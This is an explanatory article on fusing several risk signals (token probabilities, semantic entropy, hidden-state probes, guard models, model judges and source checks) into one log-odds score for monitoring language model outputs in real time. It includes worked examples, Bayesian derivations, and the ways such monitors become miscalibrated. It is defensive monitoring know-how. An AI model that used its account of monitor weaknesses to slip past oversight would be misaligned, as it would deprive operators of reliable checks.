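# Combining several risk signals into one real-time log-odds score for language model outputs

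## What a combined risk score is

A combined risk score is a single number that estimates how likely a language model's output is to have something wrong with it. A monitor, which is software that runs alongside the model, calculates the score from several measurements, none of them reliable alone. One way to combine them is log-odds fusion, which turns each measurement into a quantity of evidence, adds these quantities to a starting estimate, and converts the total into a probability. The method has no standard version. Published monitors approximate it in different ways, and some that look similar only average their scores.

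Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened. The chatbot answers 1859, the year digging began, but the canal opened in 1869. A monitor that checks the chatbot's outputs can release the answer, hold it back, or send it to a slower and better checker, which may be a person. The monitor doesn't have the correct answer, so it must rely on indirect signs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. Ideally, a group of human experts would review every output, but a deployed monitor gets only an approximate signal and must use it to decide whether to raise an alarm while the model is still writing.

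A risk signal is a number that the monitor computes from the model's output or internal state and that tends to differ between risky and safe outputs. Six kinds are common.

### The kinds of signal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If it gives 55% to the digits of 1859 and 40% to those of 1869, the near-tie is a sign that the date may be wrong. Monitors summarize these token probabilities as an average, a minimum, or an entropy, which is large when the probability is spread over many candidates. However, a model can still be confident when it is wrong. Schirmer and colleagues tested token probabilities as a warning signal on mathematical solutions written by Mistral-7B, a small open model. With the monitor set to allow false alarms on 30% of correct solutions, the least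 probable token in each step revealed about half of the wrong solutions, while a separate verifier model caught more than 90%.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. The best-known measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten attempts give 1859 seven times and 1869 three times, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten give 1859, it is zero, even if that answer is false. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) examined questions on which models had hallucinated, meaning they had produced plausible but false content. For between 39% and 99% of those questions, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into one meaning group. Token uncertainty can help with some of these cases. When all the answers fell into one group,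 its median was higher for hallucinated answers than for sound ones on six of seven datasets. The main reason to combine signals is that one can detect errors another misses, though the same experiments also found many false answers that were both consistent and confident.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers the model computes while producing each token, to predict whether the output is risky. Often it is just a weighted sum scaled to between 0 and 1. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to mark invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, their simple probe scored an invented item as riskier than a genuine one 87% of the time, against 71% for a version of semantic entropy. The training labels came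 from another language model with web search and were somewhat noisy: a human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50.

Safety classifiers, also called guard models, are separate models that developers train to classify the text itself as safe or unsafe under a written policy. A guard model should give the canal answer a score near zero, because a wrong date in a history answer doesn't violate a safety policy.

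A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess whether the answer is correct or acceptable. Judges can catch problems that simpler measures miss, but *HalluScan* (2026) notes that they also tend to hallucinate. A judge with the same wrong date for the canal will approve the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) found that signals from token probabilities and repeated samples consistently outperformed judges on question-answering benchmarks.

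The last kind of signal compares the answer with a source. The monitor splits the answer into claims, finds relevant passages, and uses an entailment model to classify whether each claim and passage agree, contradict each other, or neither. Given an encyclopedia article on the canal, this check would catch the error directly. It fails when the splitting or the search goes badly, and many open-ended requests have no trusted text to compare the answer with.

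### Cost and timing

The six kinds differ in price by orders of magnitude, and they do not all arrive at the same moment.

| Signal | Extra work per answer | Earliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | At each token |
| Agreement between samples | Several more answers, plus comparisons | After the samples finish |
| Hidden-state probe | A very small calculation | Before the first token, then at each token |
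| Safety classifier | A run of a second model | After the answer; at each token in streaming versions |
| Model judge | A run of a large second model | Usually after the answer |
| Source check | Searches and comparisons for every claim | After a complete claim |

Token probabilities require no extra computation, but many commercial interfaces don't return them. The interface Pawar and colleagues used for GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, which is too few to calculate entropy over alternatives. Probes need even more access because they use the model's hidden states, which people outside the company running a closed model cannot read.

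Where that access exists, probes add little delay or expense. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), a probe took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, while generating the answer took 4.33 seconds. Kramár, Engels and colleagues estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that using a second model of similar capability to monitor every interaction could double the cost of a service. On the narrower task of spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, their best probes matched or beat such a monitor at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost. However, they also found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones.

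Sampling needs an intermediate amount of computation compared with the other signals. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, remark that five extra samples and the comparisons between them may be negligible on a research cluster but prohibitive on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Checking sources can require more computation than sampling. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence may contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls.

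Timing matters because a chatbot usually shows its words as it writes them. A probe can give a reading before the answer begins, and *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) treats this setting separately from detection after the answer has gone through the model. Most guard models need the finished text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one version that does and another that classifies every token as it appears. The streaming version is about two points less accurate on average because it has only part of the context. A real-time combined score therefore has to be updated as the answer is written. Ten tokens in, it may use only token probabilities and a probe, and it can use all six kinds of signal only if the operator is willing to keep the user waiting.

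### What the score predicts, and how to grade it

The risk label is the fact that the score is meant to predict. For the canal answer, the label might be whether the answer is false. The label can also concern the future. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) defines risk as the probability, given the opening tokens, that the finished response will be unsafe. It estimates this probability by having the model continue from the same opening 16 times and calculating the share of continuations that a judge model marks as unsafe.

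The base rate is the share of all outputs that are risky, regardless of their signals. It depends on the model and the task. In the mathematics experiments of Schirmer and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 10% of the problems wrong, while Mistral-7B got 74% of the same problems wrong. A monitor that used Haiku's 10% as the base rate for Mistral would start with an estimate that was far too low.

A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of outputs with a score of 0.8 should turn out to be risky. A score can be calibrated without being informative. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) observe in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that a score equal to the base rate for every output is calibrated by definition, but cannot distinguish one output from another.

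AUROC measures the separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen risky output scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. (The 87% and 71% for invented names and dates above are AUROC values.) The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the output is risky and 0 if it is safe, so lower is better.

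A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Three monitors score the same four answers, two of them false and two true.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 (false) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Answer 2 (false) | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Answer 3 (true) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Answer 4 (true) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

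Monitor A's ranking is perfect because it scores the false answer higher in all four pairings of a false answer with a true one. But it gives two true answers a 95% and a 90% chance of being false, and its average score is about 0.95 when only half the answers are false. Its squared gaps are 0.0001, 0.0009, 0.9025 and 0.81, which average 0.43. That is worse than Monitor B, which gives every answer the base rate and so doesn't separate false answers from true ones. Monitor C ranks the answers in the same order as A, but its probabilities are far better.

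An operator who holds every answer scoring above 0.5 would hold all four under Monitor A. A threshold of 0.96 would work perfectly, but the operator could find it only with labelled examples. The problem is worse when scores are summed, because rescaling a signal changes the sum even if it preserves the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC. An overstated 0.95 then adds more to the total than the evidence supports.

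Real guard models behave rather like Monitor A. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them and found most overconfident. On prompts written to get past safety training, one model, WildGuard, had an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms) but an expected calibration error of 34.9 percentage points. This error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy, computed by grouping predictions with similar confidence. Newer models are better calibrated but still inexact. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report errors of about 9 points for their own guard model and 14 for Qwen3Guard.

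### Why one number needs one label

A single score is simpler for operators to act on than several separate signals. Six signals with six thresholds require a complicated set of rules, while one score needs one threshold, or two if there is a middle band to escalate. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and sends only the cases in between to a large model. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), a filter for hostile prompts, merges three scores into one and blocks anything above a set threshold. A single score is also easy to log and chart over time. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) keeps a combined score for this purpose, even though another component does the main detection. The three signals in that score have different ranges (0 to 2, 0 to 1, and unbounded), so the system has to normalise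 them before combining them.

A combined score doesn't show which signals produced it. A score of 0.5 can come from six moderate readings or from a source check that found a direct contradiction while everything else looked normal, and a reviewer would want to know which. *Sentra-Guard* addresses this by sending a case to a human when its modules disagree, as well as when the total is near the decision threshold.

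A more basic problem is that "risk" can mean either falsehood or harm. The canal answer is false but harmless, while accurate instructions for making a nerve agent are true but very harmful. Suppose the evidence gives the canal answer a 90% chance of being false and a 2% chance of being harmful. The average is 46%, which is not the probability of anything. With a threshold of 50%, the system would release the false answer because the guard model's low harm score pulled the average down. Schirmer and colleagues define "unsafe" to cover both incorrect and harmful outputs, but in their experiments they test the two separately, with a different signal for each.

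*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores a model's medical advice by counting language such as treatment directives and urgency cues. The paper explicitly states that the score does not assess correctness. For example, advice to call an ambulance immediately for crushing chest pain would raise the score even though the advice is correct.

Even "harmful" on its own can cover more than one label. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" category for content on which reasonable policies differ. When that category counts as unsafe, the 4-billion-parameter version reaches an F1 of 90.8 on the Aegis set of prompts and 68.3 on OpenAI's moderation set. When it counts as safe, the same classifier scores 76.3 and 80.7. A poor labelling method can similarly distort results for falsehood. Mittal and Mittal ran four detectors on trivia questions and got AUROC values between 0.69 and 0.89. On a second question set, where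 a word-overlap rule decided which answers were correct, the same detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59. The questions differed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule. But the rule marked about 60% of the small models' answers as correct, while published results for such models are below 30%, so it is probably the cause of the lower scores.

An operator who cares about both falsehood and harm can keep two scores or explicitly define one broader label that covers both. *SHARP* (2026) uses a broader label for four kinds of social harm and estimates the probability that at least one is present. If two independent problems have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. This differs from log-odds fusion, which combines several pieces of evidence about one problem.

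A sum of log-odds evidence can be converted to a probability only if every signal in it concerns the same label. A safety classifier can contribute to a score for falsehood, but someone must first measure how its outputs differ between false and true answers, because this difference can't be inferred from how well it detects harmful text.

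## How log-odds combination works

Once every signal concerns the same label, the rule for combining them follows from Bayes' theorem in a few lines. Let R stand for "the output is risky", S for "the output is safe", and x for one signal's reading, such as a high token entropy. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each label after the reading:

P(R | x) = P(x | R) × P(R) / P(x)

P(S | x) = P(x | S) × P(S) / P(x)

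The bar means "given", so P(x | R) is the share of risky outputs that produce this reading. Dividing the first line by the second removes P(x):

P(R | x) / P(S | x) = [P(x | R) / P(x | S)] × [P(R) / P(S)]

This is a statement about odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The last fraction is the odds before the monitor reads the signal, which come from the base rate. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the reading is on risky outputs than on safe ones. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

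logit P(R | x) = logit P(R) + ln [P(x | R) / P(x | S)]

Logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the last term is the weight of evidence. This weight is positive when the reading is more common on risky outputs, negative when it is more common on safe ones, and zero when it is equally common on both.

Nothing so far is an approximation. A second signal can also enter exactly, through the chain rule that *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) sets out. The first reading adds its own weight, and the second adds

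ln [P(x₂ | x₁, R) / P(x₂ | x₁, S)]

The term for x₂ given x₁ compares how often x₂ occurs in risky and in safe outputs that have already shown x₁. Estimating it requires labelled examples of every combination of readings. Six signals with ten levels each have a million combinations, and no operator has enough labelled outputs to cover them all.

Conditional independence enters at this point. The monitor assumes that, among risky outputs, x₂ is equally common whether or not x₁ occurred, and that the same holds among safe outputs. P(x₂ | x₁, R) then becomes P(x₂ | R), the million combinations shrink to sixty separate levels, and the weights simply add:

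logit P(R | x₁, …, xₙ) = logit P(R) + Σ ln [P(xᵢ | R) / P(xᵢ | S)]

Adding the signals' log-odds contributions assumes that the signals are independent among false answers and also among true ones, as *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (2014) specifies. The signals can still be correlated across all answers, since two good detectors of false answers will often fire on the same ones. Token entropy and disagreement between samples probably violate the assumption, because an obscure question can raise both even when the answer is right. The sum then counts some evidence twice.

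### Where the rule comes from

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described the idea in 1878. He argued that when two entirely independent arguments agree, they should produce a belief equal to the sum of the beliefs each would produce alone (quoted in *A defense of Columbo*, 2010).

Alan Turing used the rule for codebreaking during the Second World War. Turing (2015), *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that Britain declassified decades later, explains it with invented statistics about a dead man. In the example, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. This man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. These facts are 2.67, 2.4 and 10 times as common among heart-failure deaths as among others. Turing measured evidence in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the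 ratio, so the three facts contribute 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans. Adding these to the starting odds of −6 decibans gives 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

As Turing explained it, the independence assumption means that if we already know the man died of heart failure, learning that he slept on the ground floor must not make it any more likely that he died in his bed. When he applied the method to successive letters of a cipher, he admitted that the assumption was "not quite correct" but called it "a useful approximation".

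I. J. Good's *Weight of Evidence* (1985) states the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". It also notes that independence between pieces of evidence usually requires each hypothesis to be simple, meaning that it fixes a probability for every possible observation. "The answer is false" is not simple in this sense because it covers wrong dates, invented citations and bad arithmetic, each with its own pattern of signal readings. One signal's reading can therefore be evidence of the kind of error, and so of what the other signals will show.

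In machine learning, the same rule is called naive Bayes, where "naive" refers to the independence assumption. Some early expert systems used similar rules without the theory behind them. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) notes a striking resemblance between adding log likelihood ratios and the improvised scoring scheme of INTERNIST-1, a medical diagnosis program.

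### A worked example

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's history answers are false, and the monitor has three readings for an answer that dates the Suez Canal to 1859. The token probabilities show a near-tie between two dates, which is 6 times as common on false answers as on true ones. The hidden-state probe gives a score that is 4 times as common on false answers. A model judge approves the answer, and approval is half as common on false answers.

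| Reading | Likelihood ratio | Added to the log-odds | Running log-odds | Probability of falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | | −3.89 | 2.0% |
| Near-tie in token probabilities | 6 | +1.79 | −2.10 | 10.9% |
| Probe score | 4 | +1.39 | −0.71 | 32.9% |
| Judge's approval | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.41 | 19.7% |

The order of the rows doesn't affect the final log-odds score. The monitor converts this score to a probability by computing 1/(1 + e^1.41), which is 0.196.

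Counting answers gives the same result. Together, the three readings are 6 × 4 × 0.5 = 12 times as common on false answers as on true ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are false and 9,800 are true. If 12% of the false answers and 1% of the true ones show this combination, it appears on 24 false answers and 98 true ones. Of the 122 answers that show it, 24 are false, or 19.7%.

The result is low because the starting estimate was very low, even though two of the three signals point clearly towards an error. With the same readings, the probability would be 75% at a base rate of 20% and 92% at a base rate of 50%. Changing the base rate changes only the starting point, not the three numbers added to it. The monitor can also store those numbers with the score, so that a reviewer can see that the judge lowered the total and the other two signals raised it.

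Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the same evidence can move them by the same amount from any starting point. Good shows why adding changes in probability directly would not work. A rise of 25 percentage points takes 50% to 75%, but it also takes 75% to certainty, which needs far stronger evidence, and it would take 90% to an impossible 115%.

### Signals that already include the base rate

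The most common mistake in applying the rule is to count the base rate several times. Many detectors output a probability of risk instead of a likelihood ratio, and a calibrated probability already includes a base rate. In the canal example, three such detectors would output 10.9%, 7.5% and 1.0%, since each starts from the 2% base rate and adjusts it for its own evidence. Their log-odds are −2.10, −2.51 and −4.59. Adding these gives −9.19, or a probability of about 0.01%, whereas counting the base rate only once gives about 20%.

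The sum includes the prior log-odds of −3.89 three times, once per detector, but should include them only once. With n detectors, the monitor has to subtract the prior log-odds n − 1 times, which here gives the correct figure, −9.19 − 2 × (−3.89) = −1.41. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, derive the equivalent correction for any number of classes. They multiply the classifiers' probabilities for a class, then divide by that class's prior once for every classifier after the first.

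When most outputs are risky, the same mistake raises the score. With a base rate of 74%, as for Mistral-7B's mathematics answers, three useless detectors that always output 74% should leave the estimate unchanged, but adding their log-odds without the correction gives 96%. The error disappears only at a base rate of 50%, where the prior log-odds are zero, so testing the code on a balanced data set won't reveal it.

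Detectors often come from data with different base rates, and a more general form handles this:

logit P(R | all signals) = logit π + Σ (logit pᵢ − logit πᵢ)

Here π is the base rate where the monitor runs, pᵢ is the probability from detector i, and πᵢ is the base rate in the data its developers used to calibrate it. If they calibrated a probe on equal numbers of false and true answers, an output of 80% adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds. In a service where 2% of answers are false, that output alone raises the probability that an answer is false to only 7.5%.

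### From a raw score to a likelihood ratio

Most raw scores are not probabilities, so measuring how much evidence each value provides requires labelled outputs. The simplest method is to sort the scores into bins and compute a likelihood ratio for each bin. For example, a calibration set might contain 400 false and 1,600 true answers. If 240 of the false answers (60%) and 160 of the true ones (10%) fall in the high-entropy bin, the likelihood ratio for that bin is 6.

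A second method uses calibration. In the same set, 240 of the 400 high-entropy answers are false, so a calibrated detector would give each of them a 60% chance of being false. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41 and those of the set's 20% base rate are −1.39. The difference is 1.79, which is ln 6 again. Developers often convert scores to probabilities by fitting a smooth curve, such as logit p = a × score + b. This also corrects overconfidence. Suppose a guard model outputs 0.95 on a balanced set, but only 60% of the outputs with that score are harmful. Taken at face value, the score would multiply the odds of harm by 19, but the labelled data support a factor of 1.5.

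It is also possible to fit a separate distribution to the scores in each group and divide one by the other. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread σ and with means m_R and m_S, the weight of evidence is a straight line in the score:

[(m_R − m_S) / σ²] × [score − (m_R + m_S)/2]

If the spreads are unequal, the line becomes a parabola, which can be unreliable at extreme scores. For example, if risky scores are more spread out than safe ones, an exceptionally low score will count as evidence of risk, even if no labelled example supports that.

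Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, use bins or learned curves in a system that estimates, as a model works on a mathematics problem, whether its final answer will be right. They have labels only for final answers, so by default they give every intermediate step the label of the answer it led to. The resulting ratios show how common a reading is on the way to a wrong answer, but not whether the current step is wrong, because a sound step can precede a later mistake.

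A developer without labelled data can ask a language model to estimate the likelihood ratio. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried this for a system that forecasts news events from web searches. Asking directly for the log ratio produced inflated numbers that often had the wrong sign. Murphy got better results by asking the model, in separate calls, to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. These ratings are only proxies for likelihoods. Even with the best version of the explicit Bayesian update, the system forecast less accurately than when a language model revised its own probability estimate directly.

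Two checks can reveal faulty ratios. Turing discovered that the expected likelihood ratio in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1, and Good recommends this as a test of the calculation. A monitor's ratios should therefore average 1 across safe outputs. In the example above, 10% of true answers get a ratio of 6 and the other 90% get 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so the average is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. This test requires fresh labelled outputs, because ratios calculated from bins always average 1 on the data used to calculate them. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) gives a stricter condition, that the weight assigned to a group of outputs must equal the weight of evidence from receiving that weight. For instance, outputs that receive a weight of +2 should be e², or about 7.4, times as common among risky outputs as among safe ones.

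### Extreme, missing and silent signals

A single extreme value can outweigh all the other terms in the sum. Kittler and colleagues call multiplying probabilities a severe rule, because one classifier can rule out a conclusion by giving it a probability close to zero. If the judge's approval of the canal answer had a likelihood ratio of 0.0001 instead of 0.5, the score would fall from 19.7% to 0.005%, even with the probe and the token probabilities unchanged. If the ratio were exactly zero, its logarithm would be minus infinity, and no finite amount of later evidence could raise the score again.

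Such values usually come from too little data. If five of the 400 false answers and none of the 1,600 true ones fall in the top bin, the raw ratio is infinite. Song and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the count in every bin. With ten bins and a constant of 1, the ratio becomes (6/410)/(1/1,610), or about 24, which is still strong evidence, but other signals can outweigh it.

A cap is a blunter way to limit extreme ratios. If the monitor keeps every ratio between 1/20 and 20, the judge's extreme approval lowers the canal score to 2.4% instead of 0.005%. Murphy adds 0.5 to both typicality ratings before dividing, which caps the ratio at 10.5/0.5, or 21. His system also keeps the probabilities it submits between 2% and 98%. However, a cap also weakens decisive evidence, such as a direct contradiction between an answer and a reliable source. An operator with enough labelled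 data to support a larger ratio for one signal can raise the cap for that signal.

A missing signal should normally add zero to the log-odds score. If the extra samples haven't finished or the source search timed out, that signal provides no evidence, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Programmers can easily get this wrong by storing a missing risk score as 0, which later code treats as a very safe result. The exception is when a signal goes missing at different rates for true and false answers. If searches fail on 30% of false answers and 15% of true ones, perhaps because nobody has written about an invented event, the failure itself has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the logarithm of 2 should be added to the score.

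A detector that ran and found nothing differs from one that did not run, because its negative result is evidence. If a detector fires on a fraction a of risky outputs and a fraction b of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is a/b when it fires and (1 − a)/(1 − b) when it does not.

| Detector | Fires on risky outputs | Fires on safe outputs | Weight of an alarm | Weight of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
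| Sensitive | 90% | 5% | +2.89 | −2.25 |
| Moderate | 60% | 10% | +1.79 | −0.81 |
| Narrow | 10% | 0.1% | +4.61 | −0.10 |

If the sensitive detector does not fire, that is strong evidence that the output is safe, because it fires on nine in ten risky outputs. The narrow detector provides almost no evidence when it does not fire. A monitor that adds evidence only when a detector fires will therefore overstate the risk of every output that its sensitive detectors do not flag.

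### Adding compared with averaging

Many systems that combine risk signals average them instead of summing log-odds. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, for example, uses a weighted average.

Adding log-likelihood ratios and averaging the detectors' estimates can give very different results. Suppose the base rate is 50% and two detectors each put the risk at 80%. Each has a likelihood ratio of 4, so together they multiply the odds by 16, which gives a probability of 94%. Averaging gives 80%. If the detectors use independent evidence, the second strengthens the case and the probability should rise. If they use the same evidence, the second adds little beyond some protection against error in the first, and 80% is reasonable.

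A third method, between these, is the logarithmic opinion pool, a standard way to merge experts' forecasts. It multiplies each signal's log-odds by a weight and adds the results. The weights usually sum to 1, which makes the result a weighted average of the log-odds. If every weight is 1 and the base rate is 50%, the method is the same as log-odds fusion.

| Two detectors, base rate 50% | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds | Sum of log-odds |
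|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% and 55% | 67.5% | 69% | 83% |
| 98% and 50% | 74% | 87.5% | 98% |
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, both detectors put the risk above the base rate, yet both kinds of average fall below the higher estimate of 80%. In the third, a detector that finds no evidence either way lowers the averages but leaves the sum unchanged. Averaging is also inaccurate when the base rate is far from 50%. In the canal example, the three detectors' estimates average 6.5%, but the correct figure is 19.7%.

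Yet averaging probabilities and summing log-odds may lead to the same decision even when the resulting probabilities differ. *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* (Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel, 2001) proves that for two classes and two classifiers, arithmetic and geometric means give the same choice. If the classifiers assign probabilities p and q to "risky", averaging gives "risky" when p + q exceeds 1. Multiplying gives "risky" when pq exceeds (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to the same condition. With three signals, the two methods can disagree. Detectors at 99%, 30% and 10% average 46%, but at a 50% base rate, summing their log-odds gives a probability of 83%.

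Kittler and colleagues show how averaging relates to the exact rule. If each of n classifiers gives a probability close to the prior, the products of the small differences are negligible, and the exact rule reduces to the sum of the probabilities minus n − 1 times the prior. With a 50% prior, two detectors at 52% give 0.52 + 0.52 − 0.5 = 54%, the same as the log-odds rule. Two at 80% give 110%, which cannot be a probability. With equal priors, the class with the largest sum is also the class with the highest average. Kittler and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic for strong signals, but in their experiments the sum rule still outperformed the other combination schemes. They attribute this to its lower sensitivity to errors in the individual probabilities. Averaging therefore has an advantage when the inputs are unreliable, but the final number may not be calibrated.

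Murphy's forecasting system averages the probabilities from five separate attempts at the same question. Averaging fits naturally here because each attempt estimates the same quantity and the attempts may find much of the same evidence. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities brought a small further gain.

Logistic regression uses the same additive form but learns the numbers from labelled data:

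logit P(R) = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The logistic regression formula is exactly the rule derived above when each s is a log likelihood ratio, every signal weight w is 1 and b is the prior log-odds. Naive Bayes sets its numbers by measuring each signal separately, whereas logistic regression fits all the weights together and can give less weight to signals that overlap. Logistic regression can also represent the rule for a simple alarm that is either 1 or 0. For the moderate detector in the earlier table, an alarm adds 1.79 and silence adds −0.81, which is equivalent to a weight of 2.60 on the alarm with the −0.81 included in b. The constant b is therefore not always the prior log-odds, and an operator who reads it as the base rate may get a misleading figure.

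### Updating the score as the text grows

The sum can also run over time. After each new piece of text, the monitor treats its last estimate as the prior and adds the weight of the new reading:

new log-odds = previous log-odds + ln [P(new reading | R) / P(new reading | S)]

Each step takes one table lookup and one addition, so the update itself causes almost no delay. The monitor can add slower signals whenever they finish, as long as it counts each one only once.

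The plain version never forgets. After hundreds of reassuring readings, the log-odds may be so low that a clear warning hardly changes the probability. Song and colleagues put an optional transition step before each update. Their model assumes that the text is in either a reliable or an unreliable state and can switch between them. In terms of risk, the step is:

risk before the new reading = previous risk × (1 − r) + (1 − previous risk) × e

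Here e is the chance of moving from the reliable state to the unreliable one, and r is the chance of moving back. With e = 2% and r = 10%, a risk of 90% falls to 81% before the next reading. After ten uninformative readings it falls to 37%, while the plain version would still give 90%. The step also keeps the estimate between 2% and 90% before each new reading, so old evidence can't build up without limit in either direction.

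The score estimates whether the model is in a reliable hidden state, which can change from step to step, rather than whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. Song and colleagues therefore call it a reliability score and offer a way to convert it to the probability of a correct answer. If 85% of cases in the reliable state and 30% of those in the unreliable state end in a correct answer, a 90% chance of being in the reliable state gives 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.30, or a 79.5% chance of a correct answer.

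The running sum is also accurate only if each reading adds new evidence, which many streaming signals don't do. The verifier that Schirmer and colleagues describe estimates safety from all the text so far, so its tenth reading already covers the first nine. Suppose the base rate is 10% and this kind of verifier puts the risk at 30% after each of ten steps. Each reading adds 1.35 to the log-odds. Adding all ten gives a probability of 99.999%, although the verifier has never gone above 30%. The remedy is to replace the verifier's previous contribution with its latest one. Song and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their tracker, whose readings are cumulative and strongly correlated. They treat independence over time as a modelling approximation and check the resulting probabilities against actual outcomes.

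## What correlation between signals does to the score

Adding evidence from overlapping signals usually makes a monitor's probability estimates too extreme. The simplest case is a signal counted twice. At a base rate of 2%, one high token-entropy reading with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the probability that an answer is false to 10.9%. If a programmer accidentally connects the same reading to the monitor twice, the monitor multiplies the odds by 36 instead of 6, and the probability rises to 42%. A third copy raises it to 82%, although the copies add no new evidence.

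The exact chain rule would have prevented this. Given the first reading, the copy is certain to match it whether the answer is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds zero to the score.

Real signals are rarely exact copies of each other, but they can overlap. The average token probability and the token entropy come from the same probabilities, and two model judges may have learned the same wrong date from the same web pages. The second signal should then add something to the score, but less than it would alone. How much less depends on a particular kind of correlation.

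### Correlation within each group

Signals can be correlated across a mixed set of false and true answers without making the combined score wrong. For example, two detectors might each fire on 60% of false answers and 10% of true ones, in a set that is half false. If they are independent within each group, their correlation across the whole set is 0.27, but adding their weights still gives exactly the right score. An operator who dropped one detector as redundant because of that correlation would lose good evidence.

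The harmful kind is within-class correlation, which is correlation among the false answers alone or among the true answers alone. Suppose the same two detectors tend to fire together on obscure questions, whether or not the answer is right. Each still fires on 60% of false answers and 10% of true ones, but the combinations change:

| Readings | Share of false answers | Share of true answers | Actual likelihood ratio | Ratio assuming independence |
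|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 50% | 7% | 7.1 | 36 |
| Exactly one fires | 20% | 6% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Neither fires | 30% | 87% | 0.34 | 0.20 |

At a 2% base rate, the probability should be 13% when both detectors raise an alarm, but the sum gives 42%. When neither does, it should be 0.7%, but the sum gives 0.4%. The score is therefore too high when both detectors raise an alarm and too low when neither does. When only one does, the score is slightly too low in this example.

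The independence assumption underestimates how often both detectors fire by a factor of 1.4 on false answers and 7 on true ones. The score uses the ratio of these two frequencies, so the errors partly cancel and leave the ratio off by a factor of 5. *When is the Naive Bayes approximation not so naive?* (Stephens, Flores Huerta and Ruíz Linares, 2017) studies how such local errors combine into the error of the whole classifier. A large correlation can do little damage if it distorts both estimates by similar factors.

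To check for the problem, an operator needs labelled outputs and must calculate the correlations separately for the risky and the safe ones.

### Equally good signals

The size of the error has a simple formula when the signals are normally distributed. We scale each signal to have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and define dᵢ as signal i's average on risky outputs minus its average on safe ones. For now, we assume that the correlations are the same in both groups.

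The logarithm of a bell-curve density for several signals contains the term −½(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m). Here x is the list of readings, m is the group's list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which in this scaling is just the table of correlations between signals. Subtracting the safe group's log density from the risky group's gives the weight of evidence. The part that is quadratic in x is the same for both groups, so it cancels, leaving a straight-line rule:

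weight of evidence = Σ⁻¹(m_R − m_S) · [x − (m_R + m_S)/2]

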